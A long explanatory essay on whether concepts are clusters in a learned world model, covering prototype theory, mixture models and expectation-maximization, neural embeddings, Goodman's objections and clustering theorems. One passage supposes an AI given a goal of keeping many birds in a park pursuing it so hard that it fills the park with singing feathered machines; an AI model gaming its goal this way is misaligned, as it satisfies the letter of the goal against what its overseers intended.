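# Concepts as clusters in a learned model of the world, and whether those clusters track what agents care about

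## The claim and the terms it uses

A concept is a mental representation that someone uses to sort things and draw inferences about them. A person with the concept of a bird can see an unfamiliar brown animal on a branch, recognize it as a bird, and infer that it hatched from an egg and will fly off if anyone comes near. The concept is distinct from the word "bird", since a Finnish speaker can have the same concept but use a different word for it. It is also distinct from the category, which is the set of things the concept covers, such as robins, chickens and penguins. People know thousands of categories. *Categories and Concepts*, a chapter of an online psychology textbook from Noba, notes that people learn most of them without careful study or instruction.

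On one account, a mind that tries to predict its observations without being told the names of things learns to represent similar things close together, and its concepts are the clusters that form. Some people also claim that these clusters are what agents care about. If so, we could use them to state goals, including goals for an AI system.

### Concepts as definitions

From antiquity until the 1970s, most theorists took a concept to be a definition. Margolis and Laurence (2003), in *Concepts*, a survey of the field, call this the Classical Theory. On this view, a concept encodes conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient for something to fall under it. The standard example is "bachelor", which breaks down into "unmarried" and "man". According to the theory, a mind decides whether something is a bird by checking whether every component of the concept applies, and it learns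 the concept by assembling those components in light of experience. As Smith and Medin (1981) describe the view, the mind needs only one summary for all birds, with no separate entries for robins, chickens or a particular pet canary.

But after two thousand years of trying, philosophers have produced very few definitions. They long took knowledge to be justified true belief, until Edmund Gettier found counterexamples. In one that Margolis and Laurence retell, Henry watches McEnroe beat Connors in the Wimbledon final on television and concludes that McEnroe is this year's champion. The network is showing last year's match, but McEnroe has just beaten Connors again. Henry's belief is true and he has good reason for it, yet few people would say that he knows. Even "bachelor" is hard to define, since it is unclear whether the Pope counts as one. People can also have a concept while being badly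 wrong about what it covers. For example, those who thought the plague was a divine punishment were still thinking about the plague, and disagreeing with others about its cause.

Wittgenstein makes the best-known case against definitions in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), using the word "game". He asks his reader to look for something that board games, card games, ball games and children's singing games all share. Patience involves no competition between players, and a child throwing a ball at a wall and catching it neither wins nor loses. He finds only overlapping similarities, which he compares to the resemblances in a family, where build, eye colour and gait are each shared by some members but not others. He rejects the reply that all games have the disjunction of these properties in common, calling it playing with words. He does not see the lack of a boundary as a defect, because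 anyone can draw one for a special purpose and people used the word perfectly well without it.

Defenders can answer that the definitions exist but are hard to bring to mind. They seem to have a stronger case with birds. When Luke Muehlhauser set out the case against definitions in *Concepts Don't Work That Way* (2011), a commenter replied that "feathered, winged, bipedal, warm-blooded, egg-laying vertebrate" appears to fit all birds and nothing else. That may well be right about birds, but whether anybody's concept of a bird consists of such a list is a separate question for psychologists.

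### Robins, chickens and vultures

Eleanor Rosch, in *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories* (1975), gave 209 students lists of 50 to 60 members of each of ten categories, including bird, fruit, furniture and vehicle. She asked them to rate how well each item fitted their idea or image of the category, from 1 for a very good example to 7 for a very poor one or a non-member. The students found the task meaningful, though it ought to seem odd if a concept were a definition, because everything that meets a definition's conditions meets them equally. Their ratings also agreed. When Rosch divided the students at random into halves, the average ratings of the two halves correlated at 0.97 or higher. In nine of the ten categories, 95% of the students gave the best example a 1.

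The students were judging typicality, meaning how good an example of its category a thing is. Uyeda and Mandler (1980), in *Prototypicality norms for 28 semantic categories*, repeated the exercise with more categories, each rated by 50 Californian students. On the same scale, the robin averaged 2.16, the eagle 2.56, the chicken 4.32 and the vulture 4.74. The bird ratings matched Rosch's less closely than those for some other categories did, with a correlation of 0.71 compared with 0.94 for clothing, and students differed a good deal about the chicken.

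Typicality also predicts how people behave in tasks that don't ask for ratings. They confirm that a robin is a bird faster and with fewer mistakes than they confirm that a chicken is, and they name typical members first when they list a category. People who hear that robins have caught a disease are more likely to expect it in other birds than people who hear the same about eagles. Typicality also shows in ordinary speech. Rosch observes in *Principles of Categorization* (1978) that people can call a penguin "technically" a bird but wouldn't say that about a robin.

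Someone can think a chicken is a poor example of a bird and still have no doubt that it is one, so none of this quite shows that membership itself is a matter of degree. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, therefore asked Princeton undergraduates whether things belonged to categories, and asked them again in a later session. The students agreed with one another about clear cases but disagreed about in-between ones, such as whether bookends are furniture. They also changed their own answers on 22% of the in-between items and fewer than 3% of the clear ones, according to the figures Muehlhauser quotes.

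Rosch and her colleague Carolyn Mervis then studied what makes some members of a category more typical than others. For *Family Resemblances* (1975), 400 students listed attributes of everyday things from six categories of 20 members each, with a minute and a half for each thing. In four of the categories they found only one attribute that all 20 members shared, and in the other two they found none. They scored each item by counting how many members of its category shared each of its attributes and adding up the counts. The rank correlation between this score and typicality ranged from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons. The five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in common, while the five least typical had two. This may be why definitions seem so plausible, since people who hear "vehicle" think of cars and trucks, which do have a lot in common.

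The explanation also applies to birds, which were not among the six categories. The textbook chapter *Nature of Categories* compares robins, which fly, sing and nest in trees as many birds do, with penguins, which do none of these things and swim expertly, as fish do. Prototype theory, which grew out of such findings, defines a concept by features that its members tend to have, rather than by conditions that every member must meet. A thing falls under the concept if it has enough of these features. Philosophers have a similar notion, the cluster concept, for a term that people apply based on several features, no single one of which is required.

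### Things as points in a space

Rosch and Mervis also had people rate how similar the members of a category were to one another. They then used a scaling program to turn the ratings into positions, with similar items close together. The items that shared the most attributes with the rest of the category were nearest the centre.

A feature is any property in which birds can differ, such as mass, wingspan, colour or the pitch of a song. If each feature has its own axis, a particular robin is a single point in the space formed by those axes, called a feature space. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who founded the discussion site LessWrong, calls it "thingspace" in *The Cluster Structure of Thingspace* (2008). The points are spread unevenly. Larger robins weigh more, for example, so robins plotted by volume and mass form a narrow string. If distances in the space match how similar people find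 the birds, then robins, sparrows, canaries and pigeons form tight clumps in a crowded middle, with eagles and falcons nearby and chickens, ostriches and penguins further out. A group of points that lie close together is a cluster.

For Yudkowsky, the points come before the category. Their positions depend on what birds are like, and a mind observes them and forms a category to fit. He pictures the category as a glow over the space, bright where the robins are and dim over the penguins, with the brightness at a point representing its typicality. He thinks a definition only needs to lead a listener to the right cluster. "Feathered flying things" does this for birds, even though it is false of penguins. A cluster may have no set of properties that all its members have and all outsiders lack, so he considers the penguin objection nitpicking.

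Much of this has older sources. Reason, who once offered bounties for precedents to Yudkowsky's ideas, notes in *Situating the Contributions of LessWrong to the Philosophy of Language* (2021) that Yudkowsky cites the pragmatists Peirce and James, while his critics point to Wittgenstein's family resemblance. Rosch wrote thirty years before Yudkowsky that wings go with feathers more than with fur, and that categories give the most information for the least effort when they follow such patterns.

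Scholz (2025), in *Conceptual Spaces Between Mind and World*, traces the geometry through the philosopher Rudolf Carnap and the psychologist Roger Shepard to Peter Gärdenfors, whose theory of conceptual spaces goes back to 1990. Gärdenfors's standard example is colour, with hue, saturation and brightness as the dimensions. The similarity between two colours falls exponentially with the distance between their points. The concept "green" is a region of this space. A concept counts as natural only if its region is convex, meaning that any point between two greens is also green. One way to get convex regions is to choose a prototype for each colour and assign every other point to the nearest prototype. This works even if there are no gaps between the groups, so a convex region does not have to be a cluster. Gärdenfors explains the division into regions by limited minds' need for economy and resists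 strong realism about categories, whereas Yudkowsky holds that the clusters exist in the world before anyone forms concepts of them.

Other terms describe how a learner might find clusters. Suppose a computer program receives a year of photographs and sound recordings from a garden, with no labels or rewards, and its only task is to predict what comes next. This is unsupervised learning, which means learning from observations alone, usually by predicting or compressing them. The program's world model is what it builds to make these predictions. (In an agent that can act, the world model also covers the effects of its actions.) The recordings never include the species of a singing bird, but the program may infer it from the song and use it to predict the plumage in the next photograph. The species is then a latent variable, a quantity that a model infers but does not observe. Latent variables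 allow a second, probabilistic definition of a cluster as a group whose features become nearly independent of one another once the group is known.

### Four claims

People who say that concepts are clusters may mean any of the following, or all of them at once.

1. The learning claim is that concepts are clusters in a representation that a mind learns by predicting its observations.
2. The convergence claim is that different learners in the same world find roughly the same clusters. Its best-known version, the natural abstraction hypothesis, adds that most human concepts are among them.
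3. The value claim is that the clusters include the things agents care about.
4. The stability claim is that a goal stated in terms of clusters therefore keeps its meaning when the agent learns more or pursues the goal harder.

The claim about learning goes beyond Rosch's work in psychology. She said explicitly that her principles concern how categories form in a culture and do not explain how children acquire categories or how adults process them.

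Someone can accept the learning claim and reject convergence. The structure Rosch describes belongs to the world as a particular creature perceives it. A dog smells things that no human can, and Rosch supposes that the world of a bat or a bee is even stranger. A dog that learned entirely by prediction might sort the visitors to a garden by scent and have no concept that corresponds to "songbird". Its concepts would be clusters, as ours would be, but different ones. Ruling this out requires a condition under which learners must agree. The leading candidate is the natural latent, a latent variable that makes the parts of a system nearly independent and that a learner can recover while ignoring any one part.

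Convergence does not imply the value claim. All observers of animals might form the concepts "robin", "bird" and "dog" and still value some things that those concepts don't capture. Rosch opens her 1978 chapter with a passage from Borges in which a Chinese encyclopedia sorts animals into kinds, the first of which is those that belong to the Emperor. An emperor could care about exactly those animals, but a learner that predicts how animals look and behave would have little reason to group them. How much people like something can also differ from how typical they think it is. Rosch told her students that a good example of a dog "has nothing to do with how well you like the thing", since they might prefer to own a Pekinese and still think a German shepherd is a better example of a dog.

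Finally, someone can accept that agents care about clusters but doubt that this keeps a goal stable. Suppose an AI system has a cluster for birds and is given the goal of keeping many birds in a park. Its ontology, the set of concepts and variables that make up its world model, might change so that it thinks in terms of gene populations and no longer has the bird cluster. Philosophers and AI researchers call this an ontology change. It may then be unclear what would count as "many birds". Even if the ontology stays the same, the system might pursue the goal so hard that it fills the park with feathered machines that sing. These might fall well inside the region of feature space that only birds had occupied before.

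The value claim could be true of a single agent with its own goals even if no other learner shared its clusters. A person who wants to give an AI system a goal also needs convergence, because the cluster the person has in mind must be the same as the one the system has learned.

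## How a learner that predicts comes to form clusters

A mixture model shows how the program in the garden could arrive at a cluster for robins just by learning to predict. The model generates each bird in two steps. It first picks the bird's cluster at random, with some clusters more likely than others. It then picks each of the bird's features at random, with odds that depend on the cluster. The cluster is the latent variable, since the program observes only the features.

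If x is a bird with features x₁, x₂ and so on, and k is a cluster, the model gives the bird this probability:

p(x) = Σₖ p(k) · Πᵢ p(xᵢ | k)

For each cluster, the program multiplies the share of birds that belong to it, p(k), by the probability of each of the bird's features in that cluster, p(xᵢ | k). It then adds the results for all the clusters, because the bird could have come from any of them.

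Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the features are conditionally independent, which means that once the program knows the cluster, learning one feature doesn't help it predict the others. Suppose that 60% of the birds in the garden are songbirds and the rest are ducks. Of the songbirds, 90% are small and 90% perch in trees. For ducks, both figures are 10%. The chance that a random bird perches in trees is 58%, but if the program sees that the bird is small, the chance rises to 84%, because the bird is probably a songbird. If the program already knows that the bird is a songbird, the chance is 90% whatever its size.

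Yudkowsky gives a human example in *Conditional Independence, and Naive Bayes* (2008). Learning that something speaks Chinese should make us think it much more likely to wear clothes, because it is probably human. But if we already know that Fred is human, learning that he lost a finger doesn't make him more likely to be a nudist. Naive Bayes assumes that features are independent in this way once the category is known. Yudkowsky says this usually isn't quite true, which is why statisticians call the method "naive". For example, babies can't talk, walk or cook, so these abilities still go together among humans. A model with separate clusters for babies and adults would remove much of this remaining dependence.

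Features often go together because they have a common cause. A robin's genes help explain both its red breast and its song, and the cluster variable stands in for those genes. But a mixture model can also divide data usefully when there is no single cause behind each cluster, so a cluster that predicts well isn't proof of a hidden essence.

### Finding the clusters without labels

At the start, the program has neither a grouping of the birds nor a description of each cluster's members. It could work out either one from the other. Expectation-maximization starts with a guess at one, uses it to estimate the other, and goes back and forth to improve both.

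Do and Batzoglou's *What is the expectation maximization algorithm?* explains the algorithm with two biased coins, A and B. Someone picks one of the coins at random and tosses it ten times, then repeats this for a total of five sets. The learner sees the tosses but not which coin produced them. A set of ten tosses is like a bird with ten features, and the coin is like its species. The sets contain 5, 9, 8, 4 and 7 heads, and the learner has to estimate how often each coin lands heads.

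Suppose the learner starts by guessing that the probability of heads is 0.6 for coin A and 0.5 for coin B. In the expectation step, it calculates how likely each coin was to produce each set. For the set with nine heads and one tail, coin A gives 0.6⁹ × 0.4, or about 0.004, and coin B gives 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. The learner therefore assigns 0.8 of the set to A and 0.2 to B. If some coins were picked more often than others, it would also multiply each likelihood by how often that coin is picked before comparing them. Li's *EM algorithm for coin flipping problem* gives the general formula for any number of coins.

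In the maximization step, the learner re-estimates each coin's chance of heads, counting each set of tosses in proportion to these weights. Coin A gets 21.3 heads in 29.9 tosses, so its estimate rises to 0.71. Coin B gets 11.7 heads in 20.1 tosses, so its estimate rises to 0.58. The learner then repeats the expectation step with the new estimates. After about ten rounds, the estimates settle at 0.80 for A and 0.52 for B.

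| Heads in the set | Weight on coin A, first round | Weight on coin A, at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 9 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 8 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| 7 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

In the example, coin A produced the sets with 7, 8 and 9 heads. A learner given these labels would count the heads and get 0.80 for A and 0.45 for B, so the learner without labels comes close. Its assignment of the set with seven heads remains uncertain, but that uncertainty is about which coin someone tossed and doesn't imply a coin halfway between A and B.

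Each round of expectation-maximization either makes the observed tosses more probable under the model or leaves their probability unchanged, so the learner never gets worse at predicting its data. But it can get stuck without finding the two clusters in the data. If it starts with an estimate of 0.5 for both coins, it can't tell them apart, so it assigns half of every set to each. Both estimates then move to 0.66, the overall share of heads, and stay there.

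### Why clustering pays

A program could store the probability of every combination of features in a table instead of using clusters. With ten yes/no features there are 1,024 combinations. Their probabilities must add up to 1, so the program has to learn 1,023 numbers. A model with two clusters needs 21: the share of birds in the first cluster, and the probability of each of the ten features within each cluster. With forty features, the table needs more than a trillion numbers and the two-cluster model needs 81.

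The smaller model is also much easier to learn. A thousand birds would give the program about one bird per combination on average, too few to estimate each combination's probability. But if the clusters are similar in size, it would have about five hundred birds to estimate each feature's probability in each cluster.

The benefit can also be measured by how briefly the program can record what it sees. Suppose there are two equally common clusters, and each of the ten features occurs in 95% of the birds in one and 5% of the birds in the other. A program that records each feature separately needs ten bits per bird, where a bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes/no question. If it records the cluster first, it uses one bit for that and about 0.29 bits for each feature, or 3.9 bits in total. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically*, an essay on the work of the AI alignment researchers John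 Wentworth and David Lorell, makes the general point that a model can compress observations only if they have structure. If the ten features were independent, a second cluster would not shorten the record, and the program would have eleven extra numbers to learn.

A program that drops a useful cluster loses the predictions that came with it. Suppose that two equally common species differ in three measurements, which average (1, 2, 3) in one species and (2, 4, 6) in the other. The program is given a bird whose first measurement is 2. With separate clusters, it assigns the bird to the second species and predicts 4 and 6 for the other two measurements. With a single merged cluster, it predicts 3 and 4.5, the averages for all the birds. The first measurement no longer helps, because the model treats measurements as independent within a cluster. A person who used one name for both species but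 still expected 4 and 6 for this bird would still have both concepts.

This argument depends on the independence assumption. The two averages lie on a line where the second measurement is twice the first and the third is three times the first. A model that stored correlations within clusters could therefore fit one long cluster to both species and still predict roughly 4 and 6. It would represent the data with a direction in the space instead of two clumps, as neural networks can also do.

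### Anderson's rational model of categorization

According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004), the psychologist John Anderson proposed in 1991 that people categorize things, such as biological species, to predict their features. Some animals fly, have wings and live in trees, and others swim, have fins and live in water, but none fly, have fins and live on land. An observer who sees a few of an animal's features can therefore infer many others. Anderson's model treats a name as another feature to predict, so hearing someone say "robin" is evidence about which cluster the animal belongs to, as is hearing the bird sing.

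A person who isn't sure which category something belongs to can still predict its features. In an example from the Psychonomic Society's *The uncompromising red of a Ferrari*, someone can't tell whether a car is a Ferrari, which is usually red, or a Lotus, which might well be British racing green. In Anderson's model, the person estimates how likely each make is to be red, multiplies that by the probability that the car is that make, and adds the results.

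Anderson's learner also has to decide how many clusters there are. *Rational approximations to rational models* (Sanborn, Griffiths and Navarro, 2010) describes the rule. Before looking at a new thing's features, the learner expects it to join an existing cluster with a probability proportional to the cluster's size, and reserves some probability for a new cluster, depending on a setting called the coupling probability. If this setting is 0.5 and the learner has seen six robins and three ducks, the tenth bird has a 60% chance of joining the robins, a 30% chance of joining the ducks and a 10% chance of starting a new cluster. The learner then multiplies these figures by how well the bird's features fit each option, so a bird with a very long neck and pink feathers would probably get its own cluster.

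Ten things can be grouped in 115,975 ways, so a learner can't keep considering every grouping as more things arrive. Anderson's procedure puts each new thing in its most probable cluster and never moves it, so the resulting clusters depend heavily on the order in which things arrive. Sanborn and colleagues tried a version that also keeps a single grouping but picks each new thing's cluster at random, in proportion to the probabilities, and found that it described people's inferences well.

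These results give the learning claim limited support. Experiments on category learning usually give people labelled examples, while the claim is about learning without labels. Other theories also fit the findings. *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory* (2026) reports that its account explains classic experiments at least as well as Anderson's model.

### Where the features come from

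The examples so far have described each bird as a list of features, such as "small" or "perches in trees". A camera records only the brightness and colour of each pixel, so we still need to explain how a learner gets from pixels to those features.

The learner may find features the same way it finds clusters, in which case features are themselves lower-level concepts. It looks for quantities it can compute from the pixels that, once known, make other parts of the image nearly independent of one another. For example, neighbouring pixels on a wing have similar colours, but once the learner knows where the wing's edge is and the colour on either side, most of the remaining variation is noise. It can then treat edges and patches of colour as new data and look for whatever explains why they occur together, such as a wing or a beak. It may then find that certain kinds of wings and beaks occur together,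 and form a variable for robins.

The learner needs a summary that makes the pixels independent and is also much smaller than the image. Without the size limit, the summary could be a copy of the whole image, which would make the pixels independent because someone who knows the image has nothing left to learn from any pixel. The learner also needs a way to search through an enormous number of possible summaries.

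Critics say that learners need built-in assumptions here. One of their examples is pi-GAN, an image-generating network whose designers built in the assumption that pictures show three-dimensional scenes. It can learn three-dimensional shapes from flat pictures, at least if the pictures are tidy enough. Yudkowsky makes a more general case in *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words* (2008), using the example of days that are good for tennis. If a day has one of three kinds of sky and one of two values each for temperature, humidity and wind, there are 24 kinds of day. Any set of these could be the good ones, so there are 16,777,216 possible concepts. A learner that considered all of them equally likely could not infer whether a kind of day it had not yet seen was good for tennis.

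A learner can do better by considering only concepts that fix some of the features and leave the rest open, such as "warm and humid". There are 109 of these, including the concept that no day is good, and an example that half of them misclassify rules out that half. But the learner can then never arrive at "sunny or warm", so the critics seem to be right that some assumptions are necessary. The first answer can still hold, because a learner with built-in limits on which features it considers can choose among those features by how much of the data they explain. However, two learners with different limits could end up with different features, and so perhaps with different clusters.

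### From clusters to directions

In *Neural Categories* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines a factory that sorts two kinds of objects. "Bleggs" are blue, furry and egg-shaped, and they glow in the dark and contain vanadium. "Rubes" are red, smooth cubes that contain palladium and do not glow. A simple neural network could predict an object's unobserved features from its observed ones. If the network has a single central unit connected to every feature, and the right weights, it is mathematically equivalent to naive Bayes.

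The songbirds and ducks show why. Before the program sees a bird, the odds that it is a songbird are 1.5 to 1. Seeing that it is small multiplies the odds by nine, and seeing that it perches in trees multiplies them by nine again, which gives odds of about 120 to 1. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so a unit in a network can do the same calculation by adding up a weight for each feature. An S-shaped function then turns the total into a probability. The total measures how far the bird lies along a direction in feature space from ducks towards songbirds, so a learner can use that direction to detect the songbird cluster.

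Larger networks learn the features as well as the weights. Suppose a network has to predict the next word of a text. It turns the words so far into a list of numbers, often thousands of them, and passes the list through many layers that each transform it. A final step uses the last list to score each possible next word. The list at any layer is called an embedding, and it is a point in a space with one dimension per number. At first the points are in more or less random places. Training then changes the weights in small steps that raise the probability the network gives to the words that actually came next.

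Learning to predict the next word tends to give similar things similar embeddings. "The robin sat on the" and "The sparrow sat on the" have nearly the same continuations, so the network has to give possible next words similar scores in both cases. The easiest way is to give the two phrases similar embeddings, which the final step then turns into similar scores. The embeddings may still differ in ways the final step ignores. They also need to differ in some respects if the text goes on to mention a red breast, which is more likely for the robin.

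But the points need not form separate clumps. Birds vary continuously in size, so a network could represent a bird's size by how far its point lies along a line, with birds all along it. A network also needs fewer directions than clumps when properties combine freely. If ten yes/no properties can occur in any combination, it would need 1,024 clumps to give each combination its own, but it could instead use ten directions and add together the ones that apply. A concept such as "bird" might then be a region containing all the points that lie far enough in a certain direction, with no gap separating them from other points.

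A network needs a curve to represent some concepts, such as the days of the week, because a straight line puts one pair of neighbouring days, such as Sunday and Monday, at opposite ends. A circle can put every day next to both its neighbours. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2025) found such circles for days and months in the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They also found that models used the circles to work out what day it would be some number of days later.

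Gurnee, Ameisen, Kauvar and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found a more complicated curve in Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model continues a text with lines of a fixed width, it has to predict where the next line break will come. It tracks the number of characters in the current line as a position on a curve that bends through several dimensions. The curve is a compromise between a straight line, which would make it hard to tell 41 characters from 42, and a separate dimension for every possible count, which would require too many dimensions.

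Prediction doesn't always produce clusters if a cluster has to be a clump of points. The probabilistic definition covers more cases, because a variable that makes other things independent can be continuous. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* gives the example of a gas's temperature, which captures almost all the information that one part of the gas carries about a distant part. Temperature values don't form clumps, but temperature makes other variables nearly independent, as a bird's species does. The claim that prediction leads a learner to form clusters is more plausible if it is about such variables in general, with clumps as the special case in which the variable takes a few distinct values.

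### Predictors without concepts

A sceptic can go further and doubt that a good predictor needs any such variables. It could learn that 90% of blue objects are egg-shaped, that 80% of furry, glowing objects are flexible, and so on, without ever dividing objects into bleggs and rubes. It has to get the density right, meaning how probable each point in the space is, and a sum of clusters is just one way to describe that. Yudkowsky himself observes that someone who already had the whole probability distribution would have no reason to draw boundaries in it.

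A learner can predict well without forming concepts like "robin" or "tree". In the exemplar models that some psychologists favour, a learner stores every example it has met and judges a new thing by its similarity to them all. Sanborn and colleagues describe this as a mixture model in which every stored example is its own cluster, so each cluster is a memory of a particular bird rather than a concept of a robin. An extreme case is AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. It predicts by considering every computer program that could have produced its observations, and could in principle simulate a garden particle by particle without ever using the concept of a tree.

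The usual reply is that real minds have limited computing power. A brain or a computer can't follow every particle in a garden or store a table with a trillion entries, so it has to use a short description. Where the world contains robins, a variable for robins makes that description shorter. According to *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically*, this pressure should be strongest on agents that have to be very good at predicting and steering the world.

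The reply works against AIXI and the full table, but it doesn't show that every short description contains concepts. With ten yes/no features, a model could store how common each feature is and how strongly each pair goes together. That takes 55 numbers, more than the 21 for two clusters but far fewer than the 1,023 for the full table. The pairwise model is often harder to use, though. To predict one feature when most of the others are unknown, it generally has to add up the probabilities of very many combinations, while the cluster model only has to update its estimate of which cluster the object belongs to. Limited computation therefore favours variables like "robin" where the world has the structure to support them, but it doesn't guarantee that a learner will have a separate variable for each human concept.

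Even if a network has such variables, they may be hard to find. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* compares a network to a compressed file, which can contain a clear text without any legible words. According to the paper, people who look inside a brain or a network probably won't see anything that resembles a probabilistic model, though such a model may describe its behaviour well. To point to a network's concept of a bird, a researcher would first have to work out how the network encodes it.

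## Which features count: the objection that clusters are arbitrary

Any learner that sorts birds into clusters has to describe them by some features and not others. Critics of the cluster account argue that this makes the clusters arbitrary. Clusters group similar things, but they say that how similar two things are depends on which features we count and how much weight we give each, and that the data don't determine either choice. If they are right, people can get almost any clusters they like by choosing suitable features, and they have little reason to think, as Yudkowsky does, that clusters exist in the world before anyone forms concepts of them.

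### Goodman on similarity

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the best-known case for these premises in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972). He argues that if two things only have to share one property to be similar, everything is similar to everything else, and if they have to share all their properties, no two things are similar. He also argues that we can't measure how similar two things are by counting the properties they share. If every set of things counts as a property, any two things share exactly as many properties as any other two, so a robin shares as many with a penguin as with a sparrow.

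He then considers counting only the important properties, but thinks that importance changes too easily with the situation. At an airport, a spectator might sort the luggage by shape and colour, the pilot by weight, and the passengers by owner and destination. In another of his examples, one glass holds water, a second holds hydrochloric acid, and a third holds water turned red by a drop of vegetable dye. The first two look most alike because both are colourless, but a thirsty person would do better to group the first with the third, since both contain water.

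We can avoid the ambiguity by naming the respect in which two things are similar, but Goodman thinks the notion of similarity then adds nothing. To call two things similar in being red is just to call them both red. Even when we compare things on a single dimension, the closest pair may not seem the most similar. Middle C is closer in frequency to the D next to it than to the C an octave higher, but the two Cs may well sound more alike.

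Goodman concedes to psychologists that if many laboratory methods produce nearly the same map of a set of colours or sounds, distance on the map can be a standard measure of similarity under laboratory conditions. But he doubts that it measures how similar whole objects are, since people weight an object's qualities differently from one occasion to the next. The psychologists Murphy and Medin agreed, arguing in a 1985 paper quoted in *Respects for Similarity* that the weight of a feature varies with the task and the other things present. They suspected that similarity is as much a consequence of having a concept as a cause of it. Robins and sparrows might seem alike partly because we already think of both as birds.

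### The ugly duckling theorem

Goodman's claim that all pairs of things share equally many properties has a formal counterpart, which Satosi Watanabe called the theorem of the ugly duckling because it seems to imply that an ugly duckling and a swan are as similar as two swans.

Suppose there are three ducklings. One is small and yellow, one is large and yellow, and the third, the ugly duckling, is large and grey. The extension of a predicate is the set of things it is true of. Each duckling is either in the extension or not, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible extensions. The adjectives "small", "large", "yellow" and "grey", combined using "and" and "or", can express all eight.

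| Predicate | Small yellow duckling | Large yellow duckling | Ugly duckling |
|---|---|---|---|
| grey and small | no | no | no |
| small | yes | no | no |
| yellow and large | no | yes | no |
| grey | no | no | yes |
| yellow | yes | yes | no |
| large | no | yes | yes |
| small or grey | yes | no | yes |
| yellow or large | yes | yes | yes |

The two yellow ducklings share two predicates, "yellow" and "yellow or large". The small yellow duckling and the ugly duckling also share two, "small or grey" and "yellow or large". The large yellow duckling and the ugly duckling share "large" and "yellow or large". In any collection of n things, every pair likewise shares the same number of predicates. A predicate that two particular things share must be true of both, but it can be true or false of each of the other n − 2, so any two things share 2ⁿ⁻² extensions. With ten birds, every pair shares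 256 of the 1,024 extensions.

The obvious reply is that "small or grey" isn't a genuine property, but the philosopher Quine (1969) pointed out that defining similarity by shared properties leaves us with the unpromising task of deciding what counts as a property. A simple rule may not be enough. David Armstrong, for example, accepted conjunctions of properties but not negative or disjunctive ones, and Blumson argues in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* that on this view each thing has at most one property, so no two different things resemble each other at all.

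Blumson prefers to keep all the properties and weight them by how natural or important they are. If "yellow" has a high weight and "small or grey" a low one, the yellow ducklings count as more alike. This seems right, but it concedes the critics' premise that similarity depends on weights. The theorem shows that a learner that treats all predicates equally can't prefer any grouping, so it needs some other reason to prefer "yellow". It doesn't show that all groupings are equally good.

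### Grue

One possible reason is that "yellow" is simpler. An earlier example from Goodman poses a problem for this answer. In 1955 he defined "grue" to cover things examined before some time t if they are green, and all other things if they are blue. If t is still in the future, all the emeralds that anyone has examined so far are both green and grue. They support "all emeralds are grue" just as well as "all emeralds are green", but the two generalizations disagree about emeralds first examined after t.

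Whether "grue" is more complicated than "green" depends on the words we start with. If we start with "green" and "blue", we need to mention a time to define "grue". Suppose we also define "bleen", which covers things examined before t if they are blue, and all other things if they are green. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need to mention a time to define "green", as "grue if examined before t, and otherwise bleen".

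The same problem arises for clusters. One learner might describe emeralds with the features green and blue, and another with grue and bleen. Today both would put the same emeralds in the same tight cluster, and they would disagree only about where to expect emeralds seen after t.

Gärdenfors answers with his convexity condition. In a space with dimensions for colour and time, green is a single connected region, but grue splits at t into a green part and a blue part. As Scholz explains, this depends on the choice of dimensions. If the space has an axis for grue and bleen, green splits instead. Gärdenfors raises this worry himself and replies that evolution shaped our spaces, since creatures with bad ones tended to make bad predictions and die. Scholz objects that unreliable reasoning can also help a creature survive. He thinks Gärdenfors ends up close to Goodman's own solution, that we rely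 on predicates that have worked before and become established in our language. In Scholz's view, Gärdenfors needs the stronger claim that some kinds are natural regardless of what minds are like.

In our language, a camera sensor responds to wavelengths without needing a clock, while a grue detector would need one. That may explain why no animal or camera we know of starts with grue. But speakers of the grue language could describe the same sensor as one whose response changes at t. So observations can't select a learner's features unless the learner already prefers some features to others, though this is no reason to expect blue emeralds.

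### From distances to clusters

Even if we agreed on the features and their weights, and so knew the distance between any two birds, we would still have to decide how to turn those distances into clusters. In *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, Kleinberg (2002) set three conditions for methods that take a table of distances and return a grouping.

- Scale invariance: if we multiply all the distances by the same number, for example by switching from metres to feet, the grouping stays the same.
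- Richness: for every possible grouping of the points, there are some distances that would make the method return it.
- Consistency: if we move points in the same cluster closer together and points in different clusters further apart, the grouping stays the same.

No method can meet all three conditions. By richness, there is one set of distances for which the method puts every bird in its own cluster, and another for which it puts all the birds in one cluster. We can multiply the second set by a number large enough that each distance exceeds the corresponding distance in the first set. By scale invariance, the method still returns one cluster. But we could also have reached these distances by increasing every distance in the first set. By consistency, the method should then still put every bird in its own cluster, so it would have to give two different answers for the same distances.

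A method can meet any two of the conditions. For example, it could keep joining the nearest points until five clusters remain, but then it could never return six. It could instead join all points less than one metre apart, but its results could change if someone multiplied all the distances by ten. Whoever chooses the method has to decide which condition to give up.

Ackerman and Ben-David, in *Measures of Clustering Quality*, think the consistency condition is at fault. In their example, a set of points forms six good clusters. Moving each cluster's points together and the clusters apart can produce three groups of two clusters each. The six clusters are as good as before, but three clusters now fit even better. They therefore propose scoring groupings instead of requiring a method to return one. Consistency then means only that such a move can't lower a grouping's score, and several natural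 scores meet all three conditions in this form.

This removes the contradiction, but a person still has to choose a score. Suppose birds are perched every ten centimetres along two parallel wires, each ten metres long and a metre apart. One of the scores that Ackerman and Ben-David propose compares the longest gap a bird must cross to move around within its cluster with the shortest distance between clusters. By this score, the best way to form two clusters is clearly one per wire. A popular method called k-means instead minimizes the average squared distance from the birds to the centre of their cluster. Under k-means, it is better to cut both wires in half, because that reduces the average from 8.5 to about 2.4 square metres.

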